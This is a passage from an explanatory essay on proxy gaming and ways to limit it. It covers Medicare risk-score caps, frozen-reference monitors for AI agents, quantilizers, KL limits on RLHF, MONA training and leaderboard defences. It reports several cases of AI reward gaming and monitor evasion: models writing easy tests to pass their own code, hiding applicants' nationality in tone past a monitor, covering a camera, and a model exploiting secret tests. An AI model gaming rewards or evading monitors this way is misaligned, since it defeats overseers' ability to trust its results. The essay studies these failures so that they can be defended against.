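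The moving rule was also weaker than it looks in the formula, which starts each new comparison from the capped score. CMS instead starts from the score the group actually recorded in the reference year. If a group's recorded score jumps from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2021 and stays there, the cap limits it to 1.03 in 2021. In 2023 the reference year is 2021, so Medicare accepts the full 1.10, and the cap has only delayed the increase.

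### The second cap and the closed exemption

Fixing the starting year at 2022 did not remove earlier growth in the scores. The trial had begun in April 2021, and each year's score depends on the previous year's diagnoses, so the 2022 scores already reflected diagnoses that groups had recorded under the incentive. CMS acknowledged that some groups' scores had grown a lot between 2019 and 2022.

For 2026, CMS therefore added a second cap, which limits each group's score to 3% above its 2019 score. A fixed reference point works best when it predates the incentive to raise scores. In one of CMS's worked examples, a group's score rises from 0.950 in 2019 to 1.000 in 2022 and 1.030 in 2026. The 2026 score is exactly 3% above the 2022 score, so the first cap doesn't reduce it, but it is 8% above the 2019 score, so the second cap cuts it to 0.979.

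CMS also closed an exemption. Until 2026 the caps did not apply to a group with at least three times as many patients as in its reference year. This made some sense, since the old score is a poor guide to a group made up mostly of new patients. But fixing the reference year made the exemption easier to get. When the reference year was two years back, a group had to grow by 73% a year to qualify. By 2026, when it was four years back, 32% a year would have been enough.

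### Scaling every group down

Even with a cap on each group, the average could rise if many groups used their full 3%. CMS deals with this through the Coding Intensity Factor, which has measured from 2019 since the trial began:

factor = average capped score of all participating patients this year ÷ average score of participating patients in 2019

After applying the first cap, CMS divides every group's score by this factor, which brings the average back to its 2019 level. This prevents the scores from raising Medicare's total bill, whatever methods the groups use to inflate them, and nobody has to audit records or decide which groups gamed their scores.

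The adjustment lowers every group's score, however. Suppose two groups of equal size both scored 1.00 in 2019. One now records more diagnoses and reaches 1.03, while the other stays at 1.00. The factor is their average, 1.015, and dividing by it changes the scores to 1.015 and 0.985. The second group loses about $207 per patient because the first recorded more diagnoses, so it now has a reason to record more too.

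From 2024, CMS limited the factor to 1.01 for most groups, which protects the second group but weakens the guarantee. The second group's score falls only to 0.990 and the first group's ends at 1.020, so the average is half a percent above its 2019 level. If every group used its full 3%, the average would be about 2% above that level.

### Groups whose patients really are sicker

The caps apply equally to a group that games the system and one whose patients have become sicker. If a group's patients cost $14,000 each and that cost rises 8% relative to the country, its target rises by only 3%, leaving it $700 short per patient. The group might then avoid very sick people, which would be worse than the original problem.

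A single low year can cause a similar problem. Another group in CMS's example scores 1.000 in 2019, 0.960 in 2022 and 1.040 in 2026. Its 2026 score is only 4% above its 2019 starting point but 8% above its 2022 score, so the first cap cuts it to 0.989.

CMS relaxes the rules for some patients and groups. Patients who choose a group themselves don't count towards either cap in their first year, because the group didn't record their earlier diagnoses. Groups that specialise in very ill patients have a 10% cap instead of 3%.

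For 2024 the agency also introduced, and then removed, an adjustment for changes in a group's patients. According to NAACOS, it would have used age, sex, the original reason for joining Medicare and eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. A doctor can't change any of these by adding a diagnosis, so the adjustment was a promising way to separate real changes in patients from gaming. It would still not have accounted for some patients being sicker than others of the same age and income.

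### What the evaluations measured

The evaluations of ACO REACH measure changes in spending, but they don't isolate the effect of coding. *Evaluation of the ACO REACH Model* (Lowell, 2026) estimates that in 2023 the trial reduced spending on care by 1%, or $126 per patient, relative to similar patients elsewhere. But once the payments to the groups were included, Medicare spent 0.8% more, or $102 per patient. Inflated risk scores would produce this pattern, but so would targets that were too generous for other reasons. For instance, some targets relied on regional averages that favoured groups whose costs were already low.

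CMS's *Preview of Findings from the Evaluation of ACO REACH Model* (2025), on which the agency based its 2026 changes, likewise reports higher net spending for every type of group. Preliminary 2024 results from CMS (2026) were better, with spending on care down 2.2% but net spending up 0.2%. All of these figures cover the period before the fixed year first made a difference, so they can't show whether it worked.

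Medicare's earlier work with such groups provides more direct evidence of coding growth. From 2013 to 2016, risk scores based on recorded diagnoses rose by 2.1% a year, while scores based on patients' own answers to health surveys rose by 0.3%. Most of the gap seems to have come from how doctors recorded illness, though not necessarily because of the programme. Private insurers in Medicare Advantage are also paid more when recorded illness rises, and *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* cites an estimate that intensive coding there costs about $40 billion a year.

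### Frozen references for AI agents

A monitor can also judge an AI agent against a fixed record of its early behaviour. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares such a monitor with one whose reference keeps updating.

The frozen monitor records the agent's first 50 steps, noting which tools it uses and how many levels deep it delegates work to other agents. It then scores later behaviour:

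deviation = 0.40 × change in the mix of tools + 0.35 × average riskiness of the tools + 0.25 × change in delegation depth

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The updating monitor measures only the mix of tools and compares recent steps with the agent's growing history.

In one simulation, the share of safe tools fell gradually from 75% to 15% as the agent turned to riskier ones that the rules still permitted. A check on each action raised no alarm in 300 steps. The updating monitor's score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, because its history had filled with the new behaviour. The frozen monitor's score climbed to 0.217 by the end.

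The fall after the peak illustrates the weakness of a moving reference, but the experiment gives little evidence that the frozen monitor is better overall. In two of the three simulations, the updating monitor ended with the higher score. The frozen monitor finished ahead only in the third, when the agent began to delegate more deeply. Only the frozen monitor measured delegation depth, so its advantage there didn't come from freezing the reference.

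The frozen monitor was also slow. With the alarm set at 0.20, it didn't react to the change in tools until step 256, about four fifths of the way through the drift. Fernandez also tested the monitor on two common software frameworks for agents, but again introduced the drift deliberately. One of these tests used a simple program in place of the language model. It is still unknown how real agents drift and whether this score would detect it.

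The paper also proves that rule-violation alarms alone can't show whether an agent still behaves as it did at the start. The proof needs only two records that set off no alarm, one from an agent that has drifted and one from an agent that hasn't. No calculation on the alarms can distinguish the two agents, because the alarms are identical. The theorem is correct but modest, since it follows almost directly from the assumption that the rules judge each action separately. Fernandez believes that every practical enforcement system fits this assumption, but a budget doesn't, because it keeps a running total.

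### Long-running comparison groups

A comparison with the past mixes the effect of a system with the effects of everything else that has changed. A company can avoid this by leaving the randomly chosen comparison group in a staged rollout on the old version for months or years. The difference between the groups then measures the accumulated effect of all the releases after that version.

This also makes slow decline much easier to detect. A test needs about 4 million users per group to detect a single drop of 0.1 points, but only 1,600 per group to detect the combined drop of 5 points from 50 such releases. A fixed comparison would help against biocreep in the same way.

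In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe Google's experiments on search advertising. Showing more ads tends to raise revenue at once, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. The researchers call this "ads blindness". A short test can end before users learn to ignore the ads, so it measures the extra revenue but misses the later loss.

The researchers measured the learning by showing two random groups different ads for an extended period and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. What they learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, and good ads could make people more willing to click.

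The researchers used these results to predict long-term effects from measurements in a short test. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. If it had not kept tracking the same groups of users, it would not have had the data to discover that its short-term measure was misleading.

In a long-running comparison, users kept on the old version miss real improvements, and the company has to keep that version working and secure. The comparison also works poorly when harm spreads between users, because people on the old version suffer from it too.

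### Old references and honest change

A fixed reference becomes less useful with age. If the company's sales double, its spending on credits should roughly double too, and a 10% limit measured from the first week will stop the agent for no good reason. The company can measure credits per complaint instead, but products and prices will also change. Eventually it has to choose a new reference point, and each reset allows another round of growth. Resetting every five years is a moving reference with w = 5. The company can limit this growth by keeping an older reference alongside the new one, as CMS did with 2019 and 2022.

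Medicare will soon face this choice again. LEAD, the successor to ACO REACH, starts in January 2027 and is due to run for ten years without resetting the base years for its spending targets, according to CMS's *LEAD Model Overview*. Wakely's *Risk Adjustment*, a consultancy summary, adds that the cap on risk scores will use a fixed base year in at least 2027 and 2028. Any inflation in the base year's scores becomes part of the starting point. From 2029, CMS may change or remove the caps as it introduces risk scores inferred by AI.

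An unusual year makes a poor reference. CMS runs a related trial for patients with kidney disease, in which the reference year still moves. For 2023 it skipped the 2021 scores, which depended on diagnoses from 2020, because the pandemic might have distorted them. The national average score had fallen from 1.053 in 2020 to 1.017 in 2021. A moving reference soon stops using a bad year, but it also lets growth compound. The trial's 6% cap for late-stage kidney disease allows growth of at least 12.4% between 2022 and 2026.

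Harmless changes in the data a model receives can also set off alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that such changes are common and that false alarms about them make operators trust the monitoring less. The study used about 590,000 online transactions and simulated the months that can pass before a bank learns which ones were fraudulent. The monitors caught every artificial change in what the transactions looked like, but they missed changes to which transactions were fraudulent when the overall mix looked the same. Fraudsters try to create this situation by imitating ordinary customers.

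A fixed reference also can't reveal harm the company never measured, such as the agent's promises of free repairs, no matter how long the comparison runs.

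## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimized

Besides measuring change, overseers can limit how hard an optimizer searches for a high score. A less intense search finds fewer ways to game the score, including ways nobody has noticed.

### Picking at random from the best actions

Suppose the company with the customer-service agent has years of records of how its human clerks settled complaints. If the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, it may do something no clerk would ever do, but if it copies the clerks, it will do no better than they did.

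In 2016 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, such as the probability that a clerk would take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by predicted score and keep the best fraction q, measured by probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

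With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the best tenth of the actions clerks would take. With q = 1, it copies the clerks, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer limited to actions a clerk might take.

The bound on harm takes two lines to derive. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the others. For every action, therefore,

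P(a) ≤ p(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is zero or more and which nobody has to know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% of actions multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. No other strategy that guarantees the same limit for every possible kind of harm gets a higher expected score. Because the harm might all come from a single action, such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, where q is the fraction picked from. It scores highest by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring actions by that full factor.

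*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. In a heap of 1,000, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of being rotten. Picking at random from the 10 that score best raises that chance to at most 10%. If rot makes an apple score highest, taking the top apple always gives the rotten one.

The bound is less useful against mild gaming that is already common. Suppose the clerks gave $10 instead of the deserved $8 on one complaint in ten, and those customers left the best ratings. The clerks overpaid by $0.20 on average. An agent with q = 0.1 picks only the $10 credits and overpays by $2 every time, exactly ten times the clerks' average. On 5,000 complaints a day, it loses the same $10,000 as before. With q = 0.5, the loss falls to $2,000 a day.

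### When the guarantee fails

The bound covers harm, but a proxy can also leave out benefits. Suppose the clerks' unrecorded habits cost $100 per complaint in some ways and save $100 in others, so they look harmless on balance. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might multiply the cost by ten and lose the saving. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can overstate performance but can understate it only by a limited amount. If neither error is limited, quantilizing guarantees nothing, and copying the demonstrations is safest.

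Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Ordinary optimizers gamed the scores in all three. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, a one-legged robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizers in every task.

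The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the strictest one, which learned from the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat imitation, and only in the robot task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A quantilizer that learns from a few hundred human games only approximates the one in the proof.

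Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where it would come from. Records of human behaviour are the natural choice, but they contain people's mistakes and are of little use for tasks that no person has done.

### How the factor compounds over many steps

Most agents take many actions in a row. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, each action in the sequence can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the whole sequence can be up to

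(1/q)ᵀ

times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is 10¹⁰. A disaster that happens only when all ten actions come from the top tenth would occur once in ten billion tries under the trusted distribution. The agent causes it every time, although each of its actions is one that a clerk might take.

| Steps | Largest factor with q = 0.1 at each step | q per step that keeps the factor at 10 |
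|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.998 |

The last column shows what the agent gives up for safety. To keep the factor at 10 over ten steps, the agent can reject only the worst fifth of ordinary actions at each step. Over 1,000 steps it can reject only about one in 400, so it does little better than a clerk. The agent could instead rank whole ten-step plans and pick from the top tenth. This also keeps the factor at 10 and makes better use of it, but it requires comparing an enormous number of plans.

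If the harm at each step doesn't depend on the other steps, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the clerks', however many steps there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to choose a policy for a whole sequence of decisions, and shows that computing this policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

The assumption can fail in odd ways. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade would be ordinary, but together they could encode malicious software. The milder bound does fit harm that accumulates slowly, because the individual harms add up.

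Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits on the amount of optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict good plans as well as bad ones. The table supports that view for long tasks.

### Limits on distance from the original model

In practice, developers more often limit how far training can move a model from where it started. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

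KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original would have. The KL is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. An unchanged model has a KL of zero. If every answer the new model gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL is ln 10, about 2.3. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has exactly this KL from its trusted distribution.

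Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this distance grows. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from those labels and served as proxies. The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score follows

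gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. The researchers fitted the curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, held up better.

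*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve in methods that skip the separate reward model. But a safe distance for one model or method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training without an original model to stay close to. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized badly at a distance where neither a smaller nor a larger model collapsed.

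### How much distance the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of human feedback. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Whatever the training method,

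true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K comes from a standard inequality. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no useful information about any others.

Developers can use the two parts together to set the limit. K should grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL. A smaller K misses improvements that the data could support, while a larger one can't add to the maximum gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The maximum gain also grows slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by just 37%.

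Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two curves apart, but the square-root curve fitted better for larger proxies. The gold standard was again a model, not people, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one.

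### The previous version and the original

A limit on distance means little unless it specifies the reference point. PPO, a common training algorithm, discourages each update from moving the model far from a recent version of itself, so its reference point moves during training. Gao and colleagues point out that this controls how fast the model changes, while their curves measure distance from the initial model.

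Suppose each update can move the model by a KL of at most 0.001, and the model's behaviour is a bell curve that keeps its width as it shifts. KL grows with the square of the shift, so 100 updates in the same direction can take the model to a KL of 100² × 0.001 = 10 from the original. If the updates went in random directions, the KL would typically be only about 0.1. An optimizer that keeps finding the same way to raise its score moves the model in the same direction each time. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty for moving away from the original model.

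A limit on how far a model can move from the original stays fixed no matter how many updates follow. But it also keeps the model close to the original's weaknesses, so developers will want to switch to measuring from a better model from time to time.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like ending training early. It stopped the gold score from moving further along the curve but didn't improve the curve. PPO's built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers didn't know why. They warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

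### Rare answers with enormous scores

KL is an average, so a model can make a few answers vastly more likely and still have a small KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can make a KL limit completely ineffective when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

For example, suppose the original model's answers get an undeserved bonus larger than t with probability 1/t². A new model could give these answers with probability 1/t instead. This raises its average score by about 1 or more (t × 1/t), however large t is, but its KL from the original model is only about ln(t)/t, which is 0.007 when t is 1,000 and 0.000014 when t is a million. With a probability of 50/t, the average score rises by about 50 or more, and the KL still shrinks towards zero as t grows. Nearly all the model's answers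 are the same as before, so its true performance hardly improves.

A quantilizer can't do this, because it caps the increase in each answer's probability separately. With q = 0.1, an answer that the original gave one time in a million can become at most ten times as likely.

A KL limit works when errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, because a small KL then allows only a small rise in the average score. Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the penalty makes true performance rise without limit if true performance has no upper bound, if it and the errors are both light-tailed, and if the two are independent. They say that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails when a flattering answer gets an undeserved bonus for the flattery that makes it worse.

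They tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text and text from a chatbot. Most of the results looked like a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for the text that one reward model scored highest. A chatbot that gave this text 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13, which is large, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A chatbot could therefore gain little by exploiting these reward models in this way.

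The theorem also proves only that such a model exists, and training might never find it. Capping the score removes the problem because no answer can earn an enormous bonus. A one-to-five-star rating is already capped, but a score based on sales might not be, since a few customers can spend far more than the rest.

### Stopping before the true score falls

Developers can also stop training before optimizing the proxy starts to harm performance on the true goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards on certain squares, and trained agents on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

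Their explanation is geometric. Each possible way of behaving corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, and a reward corresponds to a direction, with points further along that direction earning more. The proxy and the true reward have somewhat different directions. Training moves the agent towards higher proxy reward, and at first this usually improves the true reward too. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After enough turns, it may be moving in a direction that lowers the true reward.

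This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the agent is moving at an angle φ from the proxy, its angle from the true reward is at most φ + θ. Anything under 90° is still progress, so training is safe while

φ < 90° − θ

With θ = 30°, developers would stop training once the agent's direction was 60° or more from the proxy. They don't have to observe the true reward, but they need a correct value for θ. If they underestimate it, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they set it very high to be safe, training stops almost immediately. Researchers can calculate the angle for a small grid, but nobody knows the angle between a customer's satisfaction and the rating the customer leaves.

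Many developers would instead stop optimizing when an independent test shows true performance falling. That works if they have such a test and it reveals gaming soon enough.

### Rewarding one approved step at a time

Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward fell less severely in short-sighted agents, which give less weight to later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses short-sightedness to target multi-step gaming, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that no single step could earn. For instance, the customer-service agent might give someone a wrong delivery date, then "rescue" the order and collect a grateful rating.

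Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize

reward now + expected rewards later

so the rating for the rescue also reinforces the wrong date. MONA trains each action to maximize

reward now + the overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer would not approve of a wrong delivery date, and the later rating no longer counts in its favour. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to detect the gaming.

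Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, with the same rewards for both.

- **Programming.** A version of Google's Gemini first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that the researchers had kept back.
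- **Loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality noticed nothing. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
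- **Camera.** A simple simulated agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the block go in. Agents that planned far ahead used one block to cover the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent did not.

In a variation on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the researchers based approval on how good that decision was. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how it turns out.

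These tests were small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell the model to write bad code at first so that training could improve it. Still, the method prevented gaming in them that a monitor missed.

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that listed the expected answers. Giving a customer $10 instead of $8 also takes one step and directly earns the rating, so MONA would not prevent it unless the overseer objected. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Smaller steps are easier to judge but leave more of the planning to the overseer.

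MONA also makes systems less capable. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, since better monitoring was cheaper and the possible harm was limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours limits on planning ahead over limits on optimization in general, because short-sighted training need not harm performance on short tasks.

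### Limits on what the optimizer learns from a score

An optimizer can also exploit a score by querying it many times. In a machine learning competition, teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their accuracy on a hidden test set. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team that knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each scores close to 50%. The team flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 1,000 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions.

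The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, prevents this by revealing less:

1. The leaderboard shows a team its best score so far.
2. When the team submits again, the software scores the new predictions privately.
3. If they beat the best score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

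With a step of 2 percentage points, a random guess changes the displayed score of 50% only if it scores above 52%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 guesses does so is about 3%. The team nearly always sees the same score throughout, so it can't learn which guesses were better.

Blum and Hardt proved that with n test questions and k submissions, the error in the best displayed score is at most of the order of

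(ln(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

even if a team bases each submission on all the earlier results. With 10,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this by only about 13%.

The reusable holdout, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2015, does something similar for researchers who ask many questions about the same data. The researcher can see a training set but not a holdout set. For each question, software compares the answers from the two sets. If they nearly agree, it returns the training set's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and deducts from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the researcher needs new data. The proof uses the same mathematics as privacy budgets, because a researcher can't tailor a result to individual records if the answers hardly depend on any one of them.

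Both methods assume that only the score leaks information. Rounding the score would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used hidden exploits to get information about secret tests.

Neither method can correct a bad measure. The gap between a reported score and the thing people care about has two parts:

reported score − true value = (reported score − average score on new cases) + (average score on new cases − true value)

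The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit the first part, overfitting to a particular sample. Gaming belongs to the second part. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent can game its reward even when what it has learned generalizes perfectly to new cases.

The delivery-charge program that listed the right answers for 12 sample orders was overfitting, and testing it on hidden orders would have shown this. The agent that gives $10 credits would pass a similar test on new customers, because they like the extra $2 as much as the old ones did.
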